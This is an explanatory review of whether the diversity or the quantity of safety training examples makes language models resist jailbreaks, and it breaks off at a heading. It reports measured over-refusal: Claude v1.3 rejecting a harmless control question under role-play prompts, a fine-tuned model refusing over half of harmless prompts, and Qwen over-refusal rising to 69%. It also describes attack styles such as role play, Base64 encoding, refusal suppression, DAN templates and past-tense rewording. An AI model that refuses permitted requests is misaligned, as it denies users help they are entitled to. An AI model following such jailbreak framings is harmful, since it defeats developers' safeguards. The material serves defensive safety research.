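# Diversity versus quantity of safety training examples as the source of jailbreak robustness

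## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to decline harmful requests or answer them harmlessly. It uses safety examples, each of which pairs a harmful or harmful-looking prompt with the answer the model should give. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. To make a model more resistant to jailbreaks, developers can collect more safety examples or more kinds of them. They usually do both at once, which is a large part of why researchers still disagree about which of the two produces the resistance.

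### How developers train a model to refuse

A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. It can then continue almost any text, including harmful text. Three further methods shape how it responds to requests.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers. A safety example at this stage could be a request for help with a phishing email, followed by a refusal and an offer to explain how to spot one.

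Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the classic form, which *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) summarizes, people rank pairs of outputs and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model is then trained to get a high predicted reward without drifting far from the original model. (DPO pursues the same objective without a reward model.) The scoring rule can reflect specific ideas about safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives each answer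 a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and uses the product *h* × *s* as the reward, so an unsafe answer gets nothing however useful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little.

Safety examples are a small part of post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources of the training prompts for the open model of the same name. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT examples (4%) come from safety datasets, as do about 12,000 of the 200,000 DPO prompts. The reinforcement learning that follows covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

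### What counts as a successful attack

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack as sending a modified version of a forbidden prompt in the hope of getting an on-topic answer to the original. Their running example of a forbidden prompt is a mild question about what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. The attack style is the technique used to disguise the request. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) sorts styles into broad families: attacks that reshape the context, such as role play; attacks that reword the request to hide its meaning; and optimization-based attacks, which steer how the model generates text.

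Researchers measure robustness by sending a model a set of attack prompts and having a judge, usually another language model, decide which answers are harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers judged harmful, so 30 harmful answers to 200 prompts is an ASR of 15%. A lower ASR is safer. When a test also includes plain harmful requests, the share of harmful answers is called the unsafe rate.

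Judges differ in what they count as a successful attack. Early studies counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal phrase. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six later judges. One, StrongREJECT, checks for a refusal and then grades how specific and convincing the answer is. Another, JADES, splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer on each. A rambling, incomplete answer could easily count as a success under the early phrase test but fail under JADES.

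Judges also make mistakes. On one set of human-labeled answers, the JailbreakBench judge agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but its precision was 64.7%. People had marked about a third of the answers it counted as successful attacks as failures. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two recent judges differed by about 30% in the ASR they gave the same models, so ASRs from different papers are not directly comparable. Comparisons within a paper are safer, but judge bias can still distort them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges give more weight to style, such as politeness and formatting, than to safety. A new training set that changes the tone of a model's answers might therefore change the ASR without changing how much harm those answers could do.

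### Why the plain request fails and the disguised one works

Yuan and colleagues sent OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same technical details about remotely igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model refused the one worded as a blunt demand for instructions and fully answered the one worded as an engineering exercise. Refusal training had tied the model's behavior to the intent implied by the wording rather than to the danger of the answer.

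*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) builds on earlier work that separates a model's internal signal that a request is harmful from the signal that produces a refusal. That earlier work finds that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without reversing the harm signal, so the model, in a sense, still registers the harm but complies anyway.

Wei and colleagues proposed two general causes of jailbreaks. The first is *competing objectives*: developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. One such attack tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic acceptance, after which a refusal would be an unlikely continuation. When the researchers changed the required opening to just "Hello!", harmful answers from GPT-4 fell from 22% of test prompts to 6%.

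The coverage view begins with the second cause, *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does. On this account, a model therefore gains abilities that its safety examples never cover, and these open new gaps in its safety. The clearest example is Base64, a standard way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read it, but presumably nobody had written safety examples in it, so the model could follow encoded requests but had not learned to refuse them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer because it mostly failed to understand such requests.

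Wei and colleagues' best evidence that coverage matters comes from Anthropic's Claude v1.3. There were signs that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the test failed on it. But for each of the 32 harmful requests in the main test set, at least one of the other attacks worked. The protection seems to have been limited to the attack style that the training covered. The model also over-refused, rejecting even a harmless control question under the role-play prompts. However, Wei and colleagues were inferring what commercial models had been trained on, and they did not train two models on different safety sets and compare them. *Jailbroken* therefore gives good reason to suspect that coverage matters but does not measure how much.

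The same paper also gives two reasons to doubt that coverage is enough. First, competing objectives come from what the training rewards, and a wider choice of examples doesn't remove that conflict. Second, attack styles can be combined. Ten styles make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a training set could cover every style singly and still miss most of what an attacker can build. The strongest attack in the study, which succeeded on 94% of the test requests with GPT-4, was a combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that attacks a model resists one at a time can succeed together. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which requires more than a longer list of examples.

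### Quantity, diversity and coverage

Quantity is the number of safety examples in a training set. Diversity is how much those examples differ from one another, but the term means little unless we specify which differences count and how to measure them. Coverage is the share of relevant kinds of harm or attack that have at least one example in the set.

Five axes come up again and again:

- harm category, the kind of harm a request aims at, such as fraud or weapons;
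- phrasing, the vocabulary and sentence structure of the request;
- persona, the imagined person who writes it;
- language;
- attack style.

The literature uses "persona" in two senses, and *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses both in a single data-generation pipeline. On the persona axis, a language model writes harmful requests in the voice of a "cunning politician" or a cybercriminal, so that wording and aims vary with the imagined author. The pipeline's attack methods also include persona modulation, where the persona is part of the disguise. A role that an attacker asks the model to play belongs under attack style. Language is similarly ambiguous, since a developer may want a model to be safe for people who write in Swahili, while an attacker may translate an English request into a less common language purely as a disguise.

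Suppose one developer writes 1,000 rewordings of a single request for help with a scam, and another writes 1,000 requests spread evenly over 50 harms and 10 attack styles. The sets are the same size, but their coverage differs. The harms and styles make a grid of 500 cells. The first set fills only one cell, which is 0.2% coverage, while the second puts two examples in every cell, which is 100%. Doubling the first set to 2,000 rewordings would not change its coverage. But the first set contains 1,000 ways of asking for the same thing, while the second contains at most two for each pairing of harm and style, so even here which set is "more diverse" depends on the axis.

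*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used such a grid, with 10 risks and 12 attack styles, to collect attack prompts for training. Its method came from *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which lists as a limitation that the categories are fixed in advance. Coverage is always measured against a chosen list, so missing an attack style that isn't on the list does not lower the score. Coverage also depends on how finely the list divides attacks. WildJailbreak, a public training set of about 262,000 prompts and answers, draws on roughly 5,700 clusters of attack tactics, according to *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026). A set that covers all 12 styles might cover very little of a list that detailed.

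### The rival positions

The coverage view holds that an example helps mainly by representing a kind of request that the dataset did not yet contain, and that the hundredth rewording of a request adds almost nothing. Wu and colleagues argue along these lines. They find that existing safety datasets concentrate on a few harm categories and mostly ignore attack styles, and they argue that this neglect of attack styles is why models trained on the datasets do poorly against jailbreaks. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a small, varied set is far more practical than a large, repetitive one when people have to check generated answers by hand.

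One argument for the volume view is that refusal may be a fairly general behavior. If it is, any safety example strengthens refusal everywhere, and what matters is how many there are relative to the millions of examples that train the model to comply. Research on the internals of models only partly supports this. One study cited in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* found a direction in a model's internal activity that mediates refusal, but later work found several independent ones. A second, statistical argument is that nobody has a complete list of harms and attacks, but a large enough sample will include rare kinds that nobody thought to list. A defender of coverage would reply that volume helps here only because it increases coverage, and much of the dispute is about whether that reply is right.

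A third camp thinks the content of the training answers matters more than the number or variety of prompts. A bare refusal shows the model what to do in one case but doesn't explain why. Anthropic hypothesizes that demonstrations don't fully specify how the model should generalize, especially when the lesson is a complex principle. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains models to draft an answer and then check it for safety. It reports strong robustness from as few as 500 examples, but also attributes some of its full model's resistance to exposure to a wider range of attack types.

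These positions can all be partly true. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that more training text helped, and they call data quality and diversity "crucial". Their largest single gain came from rewriting the answers. But they studied AI agents that behave badly in fictional dilemmas, and those results may not carry over to jailbreaks.

### What hangs on the answer

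The comparison matters because it affects how developers should spend their money. A language model can generate thousands of rewordings cheaply. New attack styles cost more because someone has to discover them, and examples in a less common language need a reader who can check them. If coverage drives robustness, developers should spend on translators and red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). If volume does, they should spend on generating and filtering more text. If answers matter most, they should spend on whoever writes and revises them.

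The answer also affects what a developer can promise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, after new robustness training. It describes both new automated attacks and regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier testing. Regression tests can catch the return of a known attack. It is harder to promise resistance to an unseen attack, one whose style has no examples in the training set, and this is where the coverage and volume views disagree most.

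The distinction also affects how to read the research. Many studies plot a dose-response curve of robustness against the number of safety examples, but an improvement along that curve may come from coverage rather than quantity. If researchers draw examples at random from a pool spread evenly over the 500 cells above, 100 examples will fill about 91 cells on average, 500 will fill about 316, and 1,000 will fill about 432. Coverage therefore rises with the count, and only a size-matched comparison, in which the training sets hold the same number of examples but differ in content, can separate the two.

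Even that can mislead when only one model is trained on each set. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training. About a fifth of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded came from the safety-training seed, which changed only the order of the examples. About another third came from differences between pretraining runs on the same data. A gap of a few points between one model trained on a varied set and one trained on a narrow set may therefore be due to chance.

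## How can the diversity of a safety dataset be measured?

Coverage is easy to count when examples are sorted into a grid of harms and attack styles, but most safety datasets are unsorted text. To measure the diversity of that text, researchers have borrowed measures from linguistics, machine translation and ecology. Each measure defines diversity differently, so two of them can rank the same datasets in opposite orders.

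### Wording

The type-token ratio (TTR) is the simplest:

TTR = distinct words ÷ all words

"How to forge a cheque and how to forge a visa" has 11 words, 7 of them distinct, so its type-token ratio (TTR) is 0.64. The ratio measures only the range of vocabulary. It also falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares diversity scores on news summaries, finds that TTR and its variants all correlate strongly with length.

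The ratio can also mislead when it is averaged across examples instead of computed over the pooled text. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) computed it within each example and then took the mean. Test sets made of one example repeated 10,000 times scored 0.887, higher than any others in the experiment, including sets of 10,000 examples drawn at random (0.870). Computed over the pooled text, the ratio for the repeated sets would have been close to zero.

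Self-BLEU does compare examples with each other. BLEU is a score from machine translation that reflects how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Self-BLEU uses the dataset's own texts as the references:

self-BLEU = average of BLEU(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) over all pairs *i* ≠ *j*

A low self-BLEU score means that the prompts share little phrasing. The score helps detect prompts written from templates, and it correlates only weakly with length. But two prompts can make the same request in different words, and self-BLEU counts them as different. Its values also bunch near zero, which makes datasets hard to tell apart. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports scores between 0 and 0.047 for six models on one set of news summaries.

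### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Rewordings of one request should therefore lie close together, even if they share few words. The usual measure is the mean cosine distance, where **e***ᵢ* is the embedding of example *i*:

mean distance = average of 1 − cos(**e***ᵢ*, **e***ⱼ*) over all pairs *i* ≠ *j*

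This average doesn't reveal repetition. When Yang and colleagues took 100 examples and repeated each one 100 times, the resulting set scored 0.634, the same as 10,000 examples drawn at random from the same pool. Only about 1% of the pairs in the repeated set are copies of each other, so they hardly change the average.

Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that mean distance also flattens out as diversity grows. If a large set splits evenly into *m* completely dissimilar groups, its mean distance is about 1 − 1/*m*. Going from 2 groups to 4 raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

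For safety data, a single distance also mixes up what a prompt asks for and how it asks. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model at OpenAI to write attacks and rewarded it for variety. They found pairs of attacks that targeted different harms but used the same device, a request for a satirical op-ed. So they estimated which directions in the embedding space encode the goal of an attack, removed them, and measured distance in the remaining space. Rewarding the attacker for this distance raised its style diversity from 0.38 to 0.48, though results varied a lot between runs. Its ordinary cosine diversity barely changed, going from 0.15 to 0.14.

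Beutel and colleagues also noticed that an attacker can raise its diversity score by padding prompts with arbitrary text, so they added a length penalty. One competing method scored as fairly diverse, but its attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye".

A related measure, cluster inertia, sorts the embeddings into a fixed number of clusters and adds up the squared distance from each example to the center of its cluster. High inertia means the examples are spread out even within their clusters.

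### Counting attack styles

Another approach is to count the attack styles in a dataset, which requires a list of styles. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, describes how to build such a list from real conversations.

The researchers started with two public collections of chatbot logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept single-turn conversations that an OpenAI moderation tool flagged as harmful. They sent those prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful answer, which filtered out requests that even light training stops. Then they read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics.

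GPT-4 then extracted the underlying request from each prompt and matched the way it was disguised to the known tactics. When none fit, GPT-4 proposed new tactics, each with a definition and the passage that showed it. This produced 105,438 tactic records, about six per prompt.

Many of the tactics were the same trick under different names. One record might call a tactic "fictional framing" and another might call it "story mode", so counting names would count it twice. The researchers therefore embedded the definitions instead of the names and clustered the embeddings with a threshold of 0.75, which produced 5,688 clusters. The less familiar ones included opening with a content warning and using humor to disguise the harm.

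The number of clusters depends on the threshold and on the number of prompts searched. *WildTeaming at Scale* lists only 66 clusters for HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers, but that figure comes from 500 prompts. A fairer comparison is with a collection of 666 "Do Anything Now" jailbreak prompts, which yielded 510 clusters. HH-RLHF does contain few attack styles, but the gap is closer to eightfold than to the eighty-sixfold gap in the headline figures.

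A count also doesn't show how common each style is. Wu and colleagues measured how often ten common tactics appear in seven datasets, including TRIDENT-EDGE, the part of their own data that uses jailbreaks to disguise requests. Every tactic appears in at least 1% of the prompts in every dataset, so all seven have 100% coverage of that list. But one tactic, hiding the request inside another task, appears in 23% of the prompts in TRIDENT-EDGE and 1% of those in HH-RLHF.

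### Entropy over harm categories

Entropy measures how evenly a dataset spreads over a list of categories. If *pₖ* is the share of examples in category *k*, then

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log₂ *pₖ*

The entropy *H* is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 if every example is in one category and log₂ *K* if the examples are spread evenly over *K* categories. The value 2 to the power *H* is easier to read than *H* itself, because it is the number of equally common categories that would produce the same entropy.

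Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to draw up 100 categories of malicious intent and a smaller model to sort the requests into them. TRIDENT-CORE, the part of their data without jailbreak disguises, has an entropy of 6.21 bits over these categories, and WildJailbreak, which they call WildBreak, has 5.49. Since 2^6.21 ≈ 74 and 2^5.49 ≈ 45, TRIDENT-CORE has the same entropy as a set spread evenly over 74 categories, and WildJailbreak the same as one spread evenly over 45. The gap of 0.72 bits amounts to about 65% more categories.

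The entropy figures must use base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the entropy of 100 categories cannot exceed ln 100 ≈ 4.61, but all seven datasets in the comparison score above 5. In base 2 the maximum is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64, and every score is below it.

Entropy does not measure variety within a category, so thirty rewordings of one fraud count the same as thirty different frauds. Developers also may not want perfect balance, which would give "Nanoweapon Support", one of the 100 categories, as many examples as fraud.

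The result also depends on who wrote the list. On the 100 categories, WildChat is slightly more balanced than WildJailbreak, with an effective 47 categories against 45. Wu and colleagues also sorted the datasets into a seven-category scheme from other researchers, and the shares they report there work out at 4.0 effective categories for WildChat and 5.6 for WildJailbreak, which reverses the order. About 55% of WildChat's requests fall under a single "sexual" heading in the short scheme, whereas the long one splits sexual content into more than twenty categories. (TRIDENT-CORE comes first on both.)

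### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng wanted a measure that would work without a list of categories. Their Vendi score starts from a similarity function, which gives each pair of examples a number from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). These numbers fill an *n* × *n* table *K*. Dividing the table by *n* and computing its eigenvalues λ₁ … λₙ gives a set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, roughly the share of the dataset that lies along each independent direction of variation. The score treats those shares as entropy treats categories:

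Vendi score = exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*)

The formula comes from ecology, where it gives the effective number of species in a population. The score ranges from 1 for a set of identical examples to *n* for a set of *n* completely dissimilar ones. Two prompts with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of about 1.75. If similarity is 1 within a category and 0 between categories, the eigenvalues are the category shares, so TRIDENT-CORE would score 74 again. Entropy over categories is in this sense the Vendi score with a very crude similarity function.

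The score avoids both faults of mean distance. Repeating every example 100 times does not change the score, and doubling the number of equally sized, dissimilar groups doubles it.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting to the Vendi Score, the order *q*, that controls how much rare items count. Suppose a dataset holds 90 copies of one prompt and 10 of another. The standard score (*q* = 1) is 1.38. At *q* = 0.1, the rare prompt counts for almost as much as the common one and the score is 1.90. At infinite order, only the largest group matters and the score is 1.11. The paper recommends low orders for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. A low order seems better for measuring coverage, which depends on whether rare harms appear in the dataset at all.

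The Vendi score's weak point is its similarity function, whose errors carry over to the score. If the function uses embeddings that mix goal and style, the score will mix them too. Embeddings greatly reduce the computation needed for large datasets, but they also limit the score. With 768-dimensional embeddings compared by inner product, even a million prompts cannot score above 768. Yang and colleagues report Vendi scores in the tens of millions for sets of 10,000 examples. These are too high to be effective numbers of examples, so they are useful only for ranking.

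### How far the measures disagree

The statistics from Wu and colleagues allow a direct comparison. The last column converts their entropies as above.

| Dataset | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Inertia | Effective categories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-CORE | 0.04 | 56.5 | 74 |
| WildChat | 0.04 | 35.8 | 47 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.04 | 32.8 | 46 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.05 | 49.7 | 45 |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.06 | 36.0 | 38 |
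| AttaQ | 0.08 | 33.7 | 34 |
| AART | 0.13 | 41.2 | 37 |

The top three datasets tie on self-BLEU, but TRIDENT-CORE has far higher inertia and much better category balance than the other two. WildJailbreak's phrasing is slightly more repetitive than HH-RLHF's, but its examples are about 50% more spread out in embedding space, so which of the two is more diverse depends on the measure. Their category balance is almost identical. AART, a machine-generated dataset, has the most repetitive phrasing but the third-highest inertia.

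TRIDENT-CORE ranks first or ties for first in every column. Its low self-BLEU is less impressive, though, because it results partly from the pipeline that made the dataset, which deletes any request whose BLEU overlap with an earlier one exceeds a threshold.

### Does a diversity score predict robustness?

All of these measures describe text, but robustness depends on what a model learns from the text. A model can treat a thousand differently worded requests as the same request, and it can also respond differently to requests that share most of their words. When Wu and colleagues rewrote TRIDENT-CORE's requests in the past tense, the ASR against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 19% to 42%. A past-tense copy keeps most of the original's words, so most of the measures above would probably count it as a near-repeat.

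A diversity score is useful only if datasets that score higher produce more robust models. The most thorough test of this kind measured general instruction following rather than jailbreak robustness. Yang and colleagues built 53 training sets of 10,000 examples each, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each set, and checked how well 11 existing diversity measures correlated with the models' benchmark results. The type-token ratio (TTR) had a negative correlation (−0.27), while mean cosine distance reached 0.76, the Vendi score 0.78 and entropy over embedding clusters 0.86. On a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, the correlations for those last three measures fell to between 0.51 and 0.63. Their own measure, NovelSum, which gives most weight to an example's nearest neighbors, reached 0.97 on Llama and 0.90 on Qwen.

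These correlations probably overstate how well the measures work. The researchers had deliberately added duplicates to 24 of the 53 sets, sometimes repeating a single example 10,000 times, and a measure can correlate well just by detecting such extremes. Five ordinary ways of picking distinct examples from the same pool gave performance scores ranging only from 1.05 to 1.32, while 100 examples repeated 100 times scored −1.35.

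In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test closer to safety, on models trained to detect toxic requests. Datasets with a higher share of distinct words tended to produce worse detectors (a correlation of −0.58), as did datasets with more varied grammar (−0.66). Datasets that used their word pairs more evenly tended to produce better ones (+0.57), and spread in embedding space predicted little. The best predictor, at 0.95, was the share of toxicity-related features inside the model that the examples activated. But the researchers had selected those features for their relevance to the task, which gave this measure an advantage over the general-purpose ones. The results also may not carry over to jailbreak robustness, because detecting a toxic request is a different skill from refusing a disguised one.

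There is less evidence for jailbreaks. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) varied the number of topics in the training data from 1 to 6 and the number of attack styles from 1 to 12, and found that these counts had no significant effect on ASR, while the volume of data had a stronger effect. This is evidence against the coverage view, but it tests only the crudest measure of diversity, since 12 attack styles count the same whether they are similar or have nothing in common. None of these teams ran the jailbreak equivalent of Yang and colleagues' instruction-following study, which would mean building dozens of safety datasets of equal size, scoring them on every measure, and testing the trained models on unseen attacks.

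## What happens as more safety examples are added?

Researchers who gradually add safety examples nearly always find that the model gets safer. The gains run out after anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of examples, and much of this variation comes from the tests used. The rate of harmful responses to plain harmful requests levels off early, while the success rate of jailbreaks can keep falling for much longer.

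### Early results on plain requests

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. They drew harmful questions at random from a public Anthropic collection, then had GPT-3.5 turn them into instructions and write safe answers. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on these mixtures and got very similar results from all three.

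Bianchi and colleagues trained a separate model to rate the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 4, and they checked its ratings against OpenAI's moderation tool. When trained with no safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall at 100 safety examples (0.5% of the mixture), and the researchers concluded that 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially.

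That is a very early plateau, but the test was easy. It used five sets of 40 to 178 undisguised prompts each, and Bianchi and colleagues expected that expert attackers could still jailbreak their models.

They also varied the form of the training prompts. Models trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on instructions. A half-and-half mixture of questions and instructions did about as well as instructions alone. So even on plain requests, part of the benefit depended on whether the training prompts resembled the test prompts, and half as many instructions were enough to get that part.

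### Larger doses at Meta and OpenAI

Meta ran a much larger experiment in 2023 while developing its Llama 2 chat models. It trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The smallest nonzero amount was about 1,000 safety examples, roughly the number Bianchi and colleagues thought was enough.

Meta's prompts were also harder, because its annotators wrote them to provoke unsafe answers, using attack styles such as role play, false premises, misspellings and languages other than English. As the amount of safety data grew, the average safety score on risky and adversarial prompts rose sharply while the average helpfulness score stayed level. The answers with the lowest safety scores gradually disappeared, which matters for jailbreaks because an attacker needs only one unsafe answer. Meta did not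 report an amount of data at which the improvement stopped. The scores came from Meta's own reward model, so they can't be converted into an attack success rate. The test also covered attack styles that the annotators already knew.

Meta stopped collecting written demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning much earlier, after a few thousand. By then the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the annotators', so Meta switched to reinforcement learning.

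In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) varied the share of their safety prompts that a model saw during reinforcement learning. The training pool at OpenAI held 5,871 of these prompts, nearly half of them harmless requests that the model should answer. A grader model checked whether short statements about each answer were true, such as that it contained an apology or judgmental language, and the results fed into the reward.

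Safety generally rose with the share of safety prompts, and the style of refusals improved most. But safety had little room to improve, because about 90% of the model's answers were already free of disallowed content after SFT on safe answers. With the full set of prompts, the figure was about 94%. The test prompts also came from the same four areas as the training prompts (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm), so these results are weak evidence about unseen attacks.

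### One training set, three tests

*WildTeaming at Scale* tested the same models on plain requests and jailbreaks. The researchers mixed 150,000 general examples, from which they had removed refusals, with 2,000 to 60,000 examples from WildJailbreak, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each mixture. They divided the WildJailbreak examples equally among four types: plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless lookalikes of each. Even the smallest mixture contained about 500 disguised harmful requests.

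The table gives the ASR in percent on 159 plain requests from the HarmBench benchmark, 2,000 disguised requests held out from WildJailbreak, and 300 prompts that combine "Do Anything Now" (DAN) jailbreak templates with HarmBench requests.

| Safety examples | Plain requests | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| 2,000 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 33.7 |
| 4,000 | 7.5 | 11.1 | 33.0 |
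| 10,000 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| 20,000 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 23.0 |
| 30,000 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 19.3 |
| 40,000 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 12.3 |
| 50,000 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| 60,000 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 14.3 |

The first 2,000 examples produced 93% of the total improvement on plain requests and 90% on WildJailbreak's own attacks, but only 68% on the DAN attacks. A developer who tested only on plain requests might have stopped there, with a model that still failed on a third of the DAN prompts.

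The DAN curve flattens at about 40,000 examples. The later differences (37, 41 and 43 successful attacks out of 300) could easily be chance. In a separate series, the researchers mixed up to 200,000 WildJailbreak examples with twice as much general data. The largest model in that series scored 14.0% on DAN, almost the same as the 60,000-example model. On WildJailbreak's own attacks, the second series kept improving slowly, from 4.3% at 20,000 examples to 1.7% at 200,000.

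The DAN prompts came from outside WildJailbreak, but the dataset probably already covers the tactics they use. The researchers mined its tactics from real chat logs, where people often try role play and orders to ignore earlier rules, and DAN templates rely on both. The curve therefore measures transfer to a new collection of prompts more than transfer to new attack styles.

### From 100 to 63,094 preference pairs

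In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested a wider range of safety-data quantities on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. They used up to 63,094 labeled answer pairs from the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, as well as a filtered subset of 5,406 pairs in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe.

They compared DPO with three kinds of steering, which leave the model's weights alone and change its internal activity while it writes:

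- contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the difference in activity between safe and unsafe answers, and adds that difference to the model's activity;
- probe-based steering trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart and uses the direction it finds;
- flow-based steering trains a small network to move the activity from an unsafe state toward a safe one.

The test used refusal suppression, an attack that tells the model not to use common refusal phrases. The untrained model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 34.9%. The table gives the ASR in percent after training on each number of safety examples.

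| Pairs | DPO, all data | DPO, filtered | Flow, all data | Flow, filtered | CAA, all data | Probe, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 | 31.8 | 34.3 | 34.6 |
| 200 | 34.7 | 33.5 | 35.4 | 27.4 | 34.4 | 34.6 |
| 500 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 33.7 | 27.6 | 34.0 | 34.3 |
| 1,000 | 31.4 | 24.0 | 33.0 | 26.3 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 2,000 | 26.3 | 12.8 | 30.1 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 34.0 |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0 | 0.3 | 35.3 | 25.6 | 35.3 | 34.9 |
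| 10,000 | 19.8 | – | 35.6 | – | 34.0 | 34.9 |
| 20,000 | 16.3 | – | 32.4 | – | 35.3 | 34.3 |
| 40,000 | 12.2 | – | 36.5 | – | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| 63,094 | 9.9 | – | 35.3 | – | 35.3 | 34.0 |

With DPO on the full data, the ASR keeps falling between 1,000 and 63,094 pairs, by about 3.6 percentage points per doubling on average. On the filtered data, it falls much faster and reaches 0.3%, or about one success in 313 attempts. The curve ends there because the test can measure almost no further improvement.

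CAA and probe-based steering stay at the untrained model's level at every training-set size, on both the full and filtered data. Flow-based steering shows no trend on the full data. On the filtered data, it gets most of its benefit from the first 200 pairs and then levels off at about 26%.

These results support the volume view in one respect. PKU-SafeRLHF consists mostly of plain harmful questions, so this training probably didn't include refusal suppression attacks, yet adding more pairs kept making the model more resistant to them. Qwen's developers may have trained against such attacks earlier, though. Guan and colleagues also tested the curve on only one attack, using fixed prompts that didn't adapt to the model's defenses, and trained only one model at each dataset size above 200 pairs.

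The results with the filtered data are harder to reconcile with the volume view. The largest run used all 5,406 filtered pairs plus 57,688 others, yet its ASR was 9.9%, compared with 0.3% for the filtered pairs alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR was 12.5% with the full data and 0% with the filtered pairs. One possible reason the extra pairs made both models less safe is that many of them do not contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one, so they teach the model to prefer one answer over another without teaching it to refuse.

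*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports an earlier plateau in models that send each piece of text through only some of their internal subnetworks. In most settings, training on 25% to 50% of the available jailbreak examples made the models about as safe as training on the full set, both against the attack used in training and on average across attacks. Results for persuasion, one of the stronger attacks, fluctuated more. The method may need so few examples because it trains on attacks that have already succeeded against the model.

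Over-refusal can increase as safety examples are added. Bianchi and colleagues found that their model trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts. DPO on the filtered pairs raised over-refusal from 48% to 69% in the small Qwen model but slightly lowered it in Llama 3.1 8B, so some of Qwen's near-perfect robustness may come from refusing prompts indiscriminately.

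### Why a curve flattens

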